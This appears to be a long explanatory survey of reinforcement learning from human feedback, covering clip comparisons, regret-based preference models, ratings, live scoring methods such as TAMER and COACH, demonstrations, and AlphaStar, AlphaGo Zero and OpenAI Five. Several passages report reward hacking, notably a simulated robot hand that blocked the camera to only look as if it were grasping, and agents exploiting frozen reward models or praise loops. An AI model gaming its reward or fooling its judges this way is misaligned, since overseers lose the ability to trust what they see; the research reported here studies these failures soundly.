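In Enduro, the contractors comparing clips tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car, which gave the agent a dense reward. The agent trained on their choices beat the same algorithm trained on the game's score. The contractors' guide mentioned only passing cars and not being passed, so the preference for partial progress seems to have come from their own sense of the game, which each of them had played for five minutes before starting.

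However, the advantage was over only one algorithm. DQN, an older one, reached a similar level on Enduro from the score alone. Human labels made up for poor exploration, and a better exploration method might have done the same.

Even without human insight, a reward model may make a reward easier to learn from. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the robots did slightly better than with the real reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest this was because the model learned to reward behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward.

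### An hour of comparisons and two hours of writing

The researchers also taught agents behaviors for which no reward existed. The best-known is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One of the researchers answered about 900 questions in less than an hour, while the robot gained about 70 hours of simulated experience. It learned to flip, land upright and flip again.

In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the work, the team compared this with a reward they had written by hand in two hours:

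reward = roll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × power + 0.05 × slide)

Here, roll is how fast the robot rotates backwards, power is roughly the work its motors are doing, and slide is its backward speed. The robot learned to flip with this reward, but the team thought the result was "a lot less elegant".

This is only one example, and the people who invented the method also judged the elegance. The hour also doesn't include the time they spent building the system. Still, the formula shows why the task suits comparisons, because it has no term for landing well or looking graceful, and a person can see both in a two-second clip.

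The team used 800 comparisons to teach another robot to run on one leg. They used about 1,300 to teach an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars, which is contrary to the game's aim. The agent did this for much of each episode, although changes in the background confused it.

### When the clips or the timing were wrong

Qbert, a game about changing the colour of blocks by jumping on them, was the clearest failure with human labels. The agent never got past the first level. Synthetic labels eventually worked almost as well as the real score, so a reward model could learn the game from comparisons. People probably found the 1.7-second clips too confusing to judge.

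Longer clips would have given people more context, but each answer would have taken longer. Christiano and colleagues found that the model learned more per clip but less per frame from longer clips. Shortening clips below one or two seconds saved almost no time, because people still needed a moment to understand what they were seeing. A single clip length may therefore suit some games much better than others.

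A second failure came from collecting all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had learned only from the agent's early behaviour and became unreliable once the agent played differently, so people have to keep comparing clips as the agent improves.

Another weakness of early labels is that an untrained agent does little worth comparing. Lee, Smith and Abbeel tried to fix this in *PEBBLE* (2021) by letting the agent explore without any reward first, so that the first clips people compared would show more varied behaviour. They also regraded the agent's old experience with each new version of the reward model, so the agent could keep learning from that experience.

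In a third case, described by OpenAI, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it were grasping. This is reward hacking, but the error was in the human judgements, not in how the reward model learned from them. More answers from the same camera angle would only have strengthened the mistake. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

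### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons are of little use if the agent never does anything promising. This is a serious problem in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, addressed it by first training the policy to copy recordings of an expert player. They then collected comparisons and trained the policy on a reward model, much as before. In some runs, the software added comparisons by assuming that any clip of the expert was better than a clip of the agent's early play.

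"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" combined clip comparisons with demonstrations and tested the method on nine games, mostly using synthetic rather than human labels. The combination beat pure imitation in seven games and exceeded human performance in two, Pong and Enduro. With comparisons alone, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Qbert, 1,100 comparisons plus demonstrations worked better than 6,800 comparisons without them. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

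The expert demonstrations weren't always helpful. In Enduro, the expert played rather badly, and the demonstrations made the agent worse. In Breakout, the extra comparisons trained the reward model to favour an expert who had missed the game's best strategy, which is to send the ball behind the wall of bricks.

Contractors also labelled some of the runs. Their labels did better than synthetic ones only in BeamRider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. One reason was that the contractors tried to encourage exploration by choosing clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere useful. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless movements, even though the approach seems similar to what worked in Enduro.

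The difference may be that catching up with a car usually leads to passing it, whereas an agent can repeatedly move toward a goal without reaching it. Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping rule prevents this by subtracting the reward for progress when the agent moves away again, but people choosing between clips have no such rule to follow.

Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether a finished reward model could train a new agent without further human help. They froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train an untrained policy. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent found loopholes in the reward model, and its predicted reward rose while its game score collapsed. Training with a frozen model did not do significantly better than the original training in any of the nine games.

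When people kept labelling during training, they could mark down a trick soon after the agent discovered it, and the researchers saw no lasting reward hacking. A learned reward may therefore need more human labelling each time a new agent is trained, unlike a hand-written reward, which can be reused for any number of agents.

### Whether people judge rewards or decisions

The Bradley-Terry formula, as Christiano and colleagues used it, assumes that people compare the rewards collected within each clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people often don't judge clips this way. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. Another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first car has lost nothing yet and the second has lost a little, so the formula predicts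 that people will tend to prefer the first clip, but most people would probably choose the second.

Their alternative is based on *regret*, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, it is

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

V is the return that the best policy would earn from a given state, and R is the reward collected in the clip. The formula for the predicted preference is the same as before, except that the negative of the regret replaces R.

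Suppose an agent loses one point for every step it takes until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the original formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If the agent starts both clips ten steps from the goal, V(start) is −10. The first clip ends eight steps away and has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. The second ends twelve steps away and has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. The regret model therefore strongly favours the first clip.

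When chance is involved, a fuller version of the formula measures the quality of the decision rather than the outcome, so buying a lottery ticket is still a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

The researchers tested this on a simple delivery game, using 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The gap is smaller than the car example might suggest. The regret model typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 57%, compared with about 54% for summed reward.

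The choice of model made more difference to learning when labels were scarce. With roughly 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-perfect policies more often than the summed-reward model, but both always did with about 180 or more. However, the researchers had chosen some of the pairs to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than a random policy without them.

Adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change the summed-reward model's prediction for two clips of equal length, but it can change which policy is best. If each step in the delivery game earned a point instead of losing one, the agent would do best to avoid the goal forever. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by removing variable-length episodes.

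The regret model's own weakness is that it assumes the person can recognise the best behaviour, which is least likely in tasks where they have little expertise. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which people need to understand only how the current policy is likely to behave, not how the best one would. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats summed reward and regret as the two mainstream models, so researchers have not settled on one.

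People's standards also depend on what they are told. Contractors in the 2017 experiments were told to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which probably pushed them towards judging summed reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested ways to influence people's choices, including training them to follow a particular preference model and rewording the question. Rewording brought their choices closer to the intended model, but the effect was significant only in some settings.

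In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) suggest that the original assumption, even if wrong, has worked because the reward model learns something more useful than the reward. If people judge by regret, the number the model learns for each action is approximately the negative of that action's regret. In the game above, a step towards the goal gets 0 and a step away gets −2.

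Ng, Harada and Russell's method would produce this same reward given a perfect estimate of the value function, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. This would also explain why human labels helped so much in Enduro, where closing in on a car improves the agent's position before the score changes.

But small errors can accumulate. If the model assigns the best action in some states a number slightly above 0, an agent may be able to travel in a loop and collect the excess forever. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend using the learned numbers to choose actions directly, without further reinforcement learning.

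### Ratings, rankings and written comments

Another limit is that a comparison gives at most one bit of information. A person who sees two terrible clips can call them equal but can't say that both are terrible. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) ask people to rate one clip at a time instead.

Christiano and colleagues avoided scores because people were more consistent when comparing clips. The 2026 method reduces this problem by using only the order of the ratings. At each training step, it takes one clip from each rating level, ranks the clips by their predicted return and calculates the average squared difference between rank and rating. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. If the order is right, the loss is 0. The ranks vary smoothly with the predicted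 returns, so the software can calculate which way to adjust the model.

In simulated tests on six robot tasks, the method learned significantly faster than four earlier methods in three tasks and ended with higher returns in four tasks. It received as many ratings as the comparison-based methods received comparisons, and each comparison requires a person to watch two clips.

In the smaller human study, eight people gave 100 ratings each on one or both of two robot tasks, using four to 12 levels. They rated the workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. Rewards trained on their ratings worked better than those from an earlier rating method. But the study did not include comparisons, so the evidence that ratings work better than comparisons comes from simulated judges, which never change their standards or lose concentration.

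Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, kept the comparisons and changed the loss. Their coefficient, which they had earlier proposed as a check on hand-written rewards, measures how well a reward's ranking agrees with an expert's. To train a reward model on it, they minimise

loss = 1 − average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the predicted returns, y is 1 if the person preferred the first clip and −1 if they preferred the second, and α controls how sharply the loss changes with the difference between G₁ and G₂. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, a pair in the right order by a wide margin adds almost nothing to the loss, and a pair in the wrong order by a wide margin adds almost 2 but never more.

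This makes the model less sensitive to mistaken labels. Suppose it scores the clip that the person rejected 5 points higher than the one they chose. The standard loss still pushes the model to change at 99% of full strength, whereas the new loss, with α at 1, barely pushes it. That helps if the person made a mistake, but if the model is wrong, it may never correct itself.

The same paper compared learning a reward with writing one. Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game where a spacecraft lands between two flags, and could see clips that an expert had compared. Six of them also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other five, and the six reported a 30% lower workload. But they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

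A reward learned from the expert's 148 comparisons, without hand tuning, reached 70% with the new loss and 50% with the standard one. The difference between the losses could easily be due to chance. The result suggests that a few hundred clicks can replace a long tuning session, although the game's built-in reward reached 100%.

The new loss had a clearer advantage in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Cars trained with it averaged 271 seconds a lap, compared with 278 for the standard loss and 276 for the default reward. However, the researchers generated those 1,429 preferences from lap times instead of asking people to judge the driving. The standard loss also lacked Christiano and colleagues' 10% allowance, which limits the damage from mistaken labels much as the new loss does.

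Muslimani and colleagues converted the human ratings from Kharyal and colleagues' study into pairs and trained agents on them. With either loss, the agents did much worse than agents trained on the real reward. On Hopper, their returns were about 1,000, compared with 2,540 for the real reward. The 2017 agents had done nearly as well as with the real reward on the same robot, but they used 700 comparisons collected throughout training rather than 100 ratings of fixed recordings. The tasks and algorithms also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the timing of labels matters more than the choice of loss.

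Better questions can also be easier to answer. *CRED* (2026) selects pairs of robot movements for people to compare. Participants in its study found these questions easier to judge and less mentally demanding than those chosen by the alternative methods.

In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) replaced comparisons with written comments. Their 26 participants watched an agent try to follow a hidden path through a grid containing furniture, and wrote remarks such as "Go above the clock and then through the toilet". A language model turned each remark into labels for particular squares. The agent followed the path perfectly in 25.5% of experiments after four comments, but in none after four comparisons.

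The participants needed instructions to achieve this. Without instructions, people told the agent to follow the grey path, which the agent couldn't see, and it never followed the path perfectly. The test also favoured comments, because participants knew the exact answer and could describe it. Four comments also take more human time than four comparisons, because writing a sentence takes longer than clicking on a clip.

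Comments helped most clearly on a Rubik's cube task, where the agent had to make an orange X on one face. An agent trained on the true reward got stuck with three of the five squares correct. With ten comments, which could name the wrong square and the colour it should be, the agent completed the pattern. Ten comparisons produced no meaningful improvement.

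## Scoring behaviour as it happens: Tetris and bowling

In live scoring, a person watches the agent act and praises or criticises it on the spot, as they might when training a dog, and the agent can change its behaviour within seconds. People who compare clips judge behaviour only after it has happened.

The best-known method is TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. The trainer has one key for "good" and one for "bad", and can press repeatedly for emphasis. From these presses the software trains a model that predicts the score the trainer would give each action in each state. After a press worth h, the prediction for the action moves part of the way towards h:

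new prediction = old prediction + step size × (h − old prediction)

If the trainer presses nothing, the prediction stays the same, since the trainer may have looked away. The agent always takes the action with the highest predicted score. It doesn't need random exploration, because if the trainer keeps criticising an action, its predicted score eventually falls below another action's, and the agent tries that one instead.

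TAMER looks only one step ahead, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. This works because the trainer's feedback already accounts for the future. A Tetris player who sees a piece leave a hole knows it will cause trouble many moves later, and can press "bad" now. This largely replaces the problem of credit assignment with the much easier one of predicting a number from labelled examples. However, the trainer has to teach individual moves and can't simply reward the final result.

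### Crediting a late button press

Tetris is slow enough for trainers to score each piece while the next one falls. Knox and Stone also used Mountain Car, a task in which a car rocks back and forth between two hills until it is fast enough to climb one. The learning agent chooses a new action about every 0.15 seconds, so by the time the trainer presses a key, the action they meant to score is over.

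The software therefore splits the credit for each press among recent actions, according to how likely it is that the trainer meant each one. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed the delay was equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. Suppose the trainer presses a key just as an action ends. That action began 0.15 seconds ago, so it gets no credit. The one before it took place between 0.15 and 0.3 seconds ago, which overlaps the window for 0.1 of its 0.4 seconds, so it gets 25%. The two before that get 37.5% each.

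### A fast start and a low ceiling in Tetris

Nine people trained Tetris agents, and at least a quarter of them could not program. Knox and Stone told them to expect about 15 minutes of training after some practice. They also promised the best trainer a bottle of vodka or a meal, so the trainers may have tried harder than most users would. Knox and Stone compared the results of each person's third attempt with published results for algorithms that learned from the game itself.

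| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Best average | Games needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method with reinforcement learning | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER was far ahead of the other algorithms after three games, but the best of them eventually did thousands of times better. Most trainers stopped scoring the agent's behaviour by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve it further. The simple linear model and the trainers' own knowledge of Tetris probably both limited TAMER, whereas the other algorithms could keep improving as long as they kept playing.

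The same pattern was milder in Mountain Car. Agents trained by 19 people led at first, but a reinforcement learning algorithm tuned to perform well across 20 attempts caught up after about five. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

### Fifteen minutes of bowling

TAMER's linear model could not learn from raw screen images. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a neural network and tested the new version on Atari bowling, in which the player positions the bowler, releases the ball and can make it swerve once.

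The researchers trained most of the network in advance so that 15 minutes of scores would be enough. This part learned from images of random play to compress two game screens into 100 numbers. The trainer's scores were then used to train only the small remaining part, which took those numbers as input. The software also stored every score and learned from it repeatedly. A typical session produced about 1,000 scores.

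The timing rule also had to change. Trainers usually gave feedback two to four seconds after the throw, once they had seen how many pins fell, so the researchers spread credit evenly over actions taken 0.2 to 4 seconds before the feedback. A rule that favoured shorter delays worked less well.

Nine people each played two games of bowling, practised training an agent for ten minutes and then trained a new one for 15 minutes. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did, which is possible because judging a throw is easier than making one.

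Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes. At about 20 steps a second, the human-trained agents had seen only about 18,000 steps in that time. In earlier published work, such algorithms had failed at bowling even after 50 to 100 million steps, scoring about 35 to 70 out of 270. So in bowling, unlike Tetris, reinforcement learning did not catch up later.

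However, the 15 minutes don't include practice or the network's earlier training on images. Bowling, the only game Warnell and colleagues tested, also suits live scoring unusually well because each throw has a visible result within seconds.

### How praise can keep an agent from finishing

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can plan further ahead than TAMER, but trainers tend to praise too much for their scores to work as its rewards. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) examined the scores of 46 people who had trained Tetris or Mountain Car agents. All but one gave more praise than criticism, including eight whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game.

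Suppose a robot is two steps from a goal, and the episode ends when it arrives. The trainer gives +1 for a step towards the goal, −0.5 for a step back and +5 for arriving. Walking straight to the goal earns 1 + 5 = 6. Stepping forward and back repeatedly earns 0.5 every two steps, which adds up to 6 after 24 steps and keeps growing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loop is worth about 25 and the direct route about 6, so an agent that maximises long-term reward never arrives. An agent that considers only the next score takes the +1 step, then the +5 step, and reaches the goal.

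Knox and Stone found such loops in practice. They asked online workers to train a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, and gave different groups agents with different discount factors. The more weight an agent gave to future reward, the less often it reached the water. Of the 42 reward models the software learned from these workers, 35 contained a loop that an agent with no discounting would have followed forever. Some trainers noticed that praise had little effect, and one reported that only the punishment key worked.

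One remedy is to let the agent keep receiving praise after it succeeds, so the researchers sent the robot back to the start when it reached the water, without ending the task. People could then train agents with a discount factor of 0.99, and these agents learned something about the goal as well as the route. When the researchers blocked the usual path, nine of the 19 successfully trained agents found another way to the water, while none of the agents with discount factors below 0.9 did.

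But this worked only when the agent could recalculate the value of every square many times between steps, which is impossible in a large environment. When the software recalculated mainly the squares near the agent, as many algorithms do, the agent tended to stay where it had already received praise, and far fewer agents succeeded.

### Praise for getting better

TAMER treats a score as the trainer's fixed opinion of an action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that this opinion depends on how the agent has been behaving. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares, but the dog's movements were scripted. In the first two rounds, some workers saw the dog walk through the forbidden squares, others saw it take a safe detour, and the rest saw it take the best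 route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

People who had seen the bad dog gave the first step of the detour an average score of +9.8 on a scale from −50 to 50. The same step averaged −18.3 among people who had already seen the detour and −10.8 among those who had seen the best route. Earlier studies found that trainers give fewer scores as training goes on, which might only mean that they get tired, but tiredness would not explain why one group praised this step and the other two criticised it.

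This can make TAMER unlearn good behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues used many quick presses to teach a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer praised it with a single press, it drove forward. One press was much weaker than the praise the model predicted, so TAMER lowered its prediction for staying still.

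Their alternative, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats a score as an estimate of the action's *advantage*, which measures how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

advantage = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, and V is the value of the state under that policy. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 0, 5 and 10. If the agent nearly always picks the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +5. Once it nearly always picks the middle action, that action's advantage is about 0, so the trainer can stop praising it. When the agent has learned the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −5.

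COACH uses each score f to change the policy directly:

change in policy = step size × f × ∇ log π(a|s)

The last term is the direction that makes the action more likely. Any praise therefore strengthens an action, even if it is fainter than earlier praise, and giving no feedback changes nothing. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH settles on a stable policy if the scores equal the advantage.

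Real scores only roughly reflect whether behaviour is better or worse than before. In the dog experiment, people who had already seen the dog take the detour should have scored it at about 0, since the behaviour hadn't changed, but they criticised it. They may have been punishing the dog for failing to improve.

A co-author of the paper used COACH to teach the wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined several skills. Because the trainer was an expert, this doesn't show how well the public would do. The software also has to account for the trainer's reaction time. The delay was set to 0.2 seconds for the robot, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extended COACH to deep networks, needed just over a second for its task.

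### Combining scores with the environment's reward

Human scores help most at the start and the environment's reward helps most later, so it makes sense to use both. Knox and Stone (2010) combined them in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, with a method called TAMER+RL. Simply adding the scores to the reward risks creating praise loops, and Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee doesn't cover live scores, which change during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, counts live human scoring among 12 families of methods with such changing signals.

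Knox and Stone tried eight combinations, and two consistently worked best. *Action biasing* adds the predicted human score to the agent's own estimate of each action's value, but only when the agent chooses what to do. *Control sharing* sometimes lets the model that predicts those scores choose the action. In both, the human influence fades over time, and the agent still learns to maximise the same reward.

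Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, dropped the idea that a score is a quantity at all. They treat "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is correct. If a trainer's labels are right with probability C, and an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is correct is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 80%, and two give 94%. With C = 0.5, the labels are random and the probability stays at 50%. The agent multiplies the probabilities from the labels by those learned from the environment's reward, so the more certain source has more influence.

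Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping on tiny versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is learning without a teacher and 1 is the highest possible reward. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, compared with 0.58 and 0.16 for action biasing, the next best method. When the teacher labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping still scored higher in Frogger (0.22 to 0.09) but lower in Pac-Man (0.13 to 0.25).

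These results probably overstate how well the method works. The software had exact information about how reliable the teacher was, and the teacher's mistakes were random. The people in the dog experiment changed their scores systematically, and more scores like those would only make the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

### Directional hints and fewer questions

Even a perfectly reliable "bad" doesn't tell the agent what to do instead. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) uses hints such as "more to the left". It trains a network to predict the hints, and this network then provides them in place of the person. In every second practice episode, the network repeatedly nudges the agent's proposed action in the predicted direction before the agent carries it out. The agent still learns from the environment's reward, whereas another method called COACH, described in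 *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019), learns a policy directly from human feedback without a reward.

In simulated billiards, 500 to 1,000 hints cut the number of training steps by about a third. Good-or-bad scores needed five times as many labels for the same gain. When a simulated four-legged robot had to walk to a goal, ordinary reinforcement learning was ineffective, but 350 to 500 hints were enough to guide it. Guiding it with scores took almost ten times as many labels. Demonstrations did better still, needing only 50 to 100 labels. Programs supplied all the feedback in these comparisons, but a person gave the hints for a final test on a real robot.

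An agent can also save the trainer's time by asking for help only when it needs it. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025), a simulated robot arm could ask only if its performance had got worse or stopped improving. It also had to wait after each question and could ask only a limited number in total. The arm learned to pick up a cube every time, compared with 61% of the time without help, and asked about half as many questions as an arm that could ask at every step.

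But a version that asked at random did equally well with slightly fewer questions, so the saving came from asking less often, and the timing made no difference to the final result. Muraleedharan and Anamika suggest that the task was too easy for timing to matter. Their helper was a program that supplied the correct action instead of a score, which is closer to taking over the controls. If a human helper had to keep watching, asking fewer questions would save them less time than the number of questions suggests.

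## Learning from human play: Go, StarCraft II and the Minecraft diamond

Some tasks have a reward that is easy to write. In Go and the strategy game StarCraft II, it can be +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In Minecraft, a game about mining and building in a huge, randomly generated world, it can be a point for obtaining a diamond. A program can check for these outcomes, so nobody has to judge the agent's behaviour. Finding behaviour that earns the reward is hard, but recordings of people playing can help.

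Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, give an example from Minecraft. The first item on the way to a diamond is a log. To get one, a player facing a tree has to hold down the attack button for 60 steps in a row, or three seconds. An agent that presses or releases the button at random succeeds about once in 10^18 tries. At 20 steps a second, it would take more than three billion years on average to get its first log.

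### A starting policy and a penalty for leaving it

Imitation learning adjusts a neural network to make a player's recorded choices more likely, by minimising

loss = −Σ log π(a|s)

Here *s* is what the player saw, *a* is what the player did, and π(a|s) is the probability the network gives that action. A step adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gave the action a 50% chance, and 0.11 if it gave it a 90% chance.

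Even a poor copy of a human player will hold down the attack button for three seconds far more often than a random agent. It therefore earns some early rewards that reinforcement learning can build on.

But reinforcement learning can erase what the policy learned from people, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Suppose the copied policy has partly learned to use a furnace, which only becomes useful after it has mined stone and iron. While it is still learning to chop wood, using a furnace earns no reward, and the many small changes training makes to the network may wipe out the skill before it is needed.

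The usual protection is to keep a frozen copy of the imitation policy and penalise the new policy for departing from it. Training then maximises

expected return − β × KL

KL is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In one common form, the divergence in a given state is

KL = Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)]

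where π is the new policy, π₀ is the frozen copy and the sum runs over the possible actions.

Suppose the frozen copy picks one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If the new policy picks each half the time, KL is 0.51. If the copy picked the second action only 0.1% of the time, the same new policy would give a KL of 2.76. The penalty is therefore fairly small when the agent shifts between actions people often take, but large when it shifts to actions they almost never take. Cornelisse and colleagues used this kind of penalty to keep self-taught cars close to human driving.

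### AlphaStar's use of human games

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. A game lasts about ten minutes, and a player has roughly 10^26 possible choices at each step. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained an agent called AlphaStar to play it (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

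DeepMind first trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II agent, to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. If each game lasted ten minutes, that is about 160,000 hours of play. DeepMind then refined the agent on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. Imitation alone produced an agent that ranked above 84% of human players.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with the result of the match as the main reward. Every agent started from the policy trained to imitate human players and was penalised throughout training for departing from it. In some games, the main agents also received extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which the player constructed the first 20 buildings and units.

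These measures were meant to solve an exploration problem. Suppose an agent has learned to win with ground troops. If it builds a few aircraft and uses them badly, it will lose more often, so it learns to stop building them. To find out that aircraft can be useful, it would have to build them and use them well over thousands of steps, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

The agents trained in a *league*, where they played against current and past versions of one another. Some, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the others. After 44 days, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players with each of the game's three races. Its opponents did not know they were playing it, so the ranking doesn't show how well it would do against people who could study its habits.

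In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues added the uses of human data one at a time.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and human strategies | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that does nothing scores 0 and the game's "Very Easy" built-in opponent scores 418. The agent that learned without human data therefore played worse than an opponent designed for beginners.

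Without the penalty, reinforcement learning from a human start added only 84 points to imitation, enough to win about 58% of games against the imitation agent. Adding the penalty gained another 380 points, enough to win about 83% of games against the agent trained without it. This suggests that a good starting policy is of limited use if the agent soon forgets it.

However, the experiment used one map and one race, and stopped after 10 billion steps. At the reported training speed, each agent in the full league processed about 19 times as many. An agent without human data might have improved a lot with more training, so the table shows how much human games helped in the first 10 billion steps, not that StarCraft is impossible to learn without them.

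### Why Go could do without human games

DeepMind, the company behind AlphaStar, had already trained a Go program without human games. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had started by learning to predict expert moves. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it overtook the earlier version after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours and 4.9 million practice games, it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

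The match doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. For a closer comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It played better at first than AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, but fell behind within 24 hours. It remained better at predicting human professionals' moves even after it became the weaker player.

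Two features of Go made this possible. One is that the agent could play against itself and still be rewarded often, though only at the end of each game. A random player would never beat a champion, but when two random players meet, one of them wins, so about half of all attempts succeed from the first game. As the agent improves, so does its opponent, which keeps the games evenly matched.

Go also has exact rules that a computer can apply quickly. A program can compute the position that follows any move, so it can try out long sequences of moves without playing them.

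This allowed AlphaGo Zero to use *search*. Before each move in training, it ran 1,600 simulations that explored promising continuations and used the network to evaluate the positions they reached. The moves that the search favoured were usually much better than the network's first guesses, so the researchers trained the network to copy them. Leaving out a small term that discourages large weights, the loss for each position was

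loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here *z* is the game's result (+1 or −1) and *v* is the network's prediction of it. The network gave each move a probability *p*, the search gave it a probability π, and the sum runs over all the moves. The second term uses the search to correct the network at every position, much as a teacher says "right" or "wrong" after each choice, whereas the result alone provides one piece of information per game.

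Search also helped AlphaGo Zero during matches. The final version had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning 75% of games.

StarCraft lacks some of these advantages. Players can't see everything their opponent is doing, so a program can't calculate exactly what will happen next, and AlphaStar did not use search. AlphaStar did use self-play, but so did the agent that scored 149 without human data, which suggests that evenly matched opponents were not enough. StarCraft strategies can also beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent that always beats its latest opponent may not be getting better overall.

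### OpenAI Five's hand-written hints

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a similarly complex game, without search or demonstrations. Two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy each other's base in a match that takes about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps for the agent. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the agent learned through self-play, with a reward that gave credit for progress during a match.

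The team wrote this reward at the start of the project, using what they knew about the game, and made only minor changes later. A win added 5 points and losing a hero subtracted 1. Each unit of gold added 0.006, and destroying certain enemy buildings added between 2.25 and 6. Killing an enemy hero also subtracted 0.6, because the gold and experience from a kill already added a lot and the reward would otherwise have counted kills too heavily.

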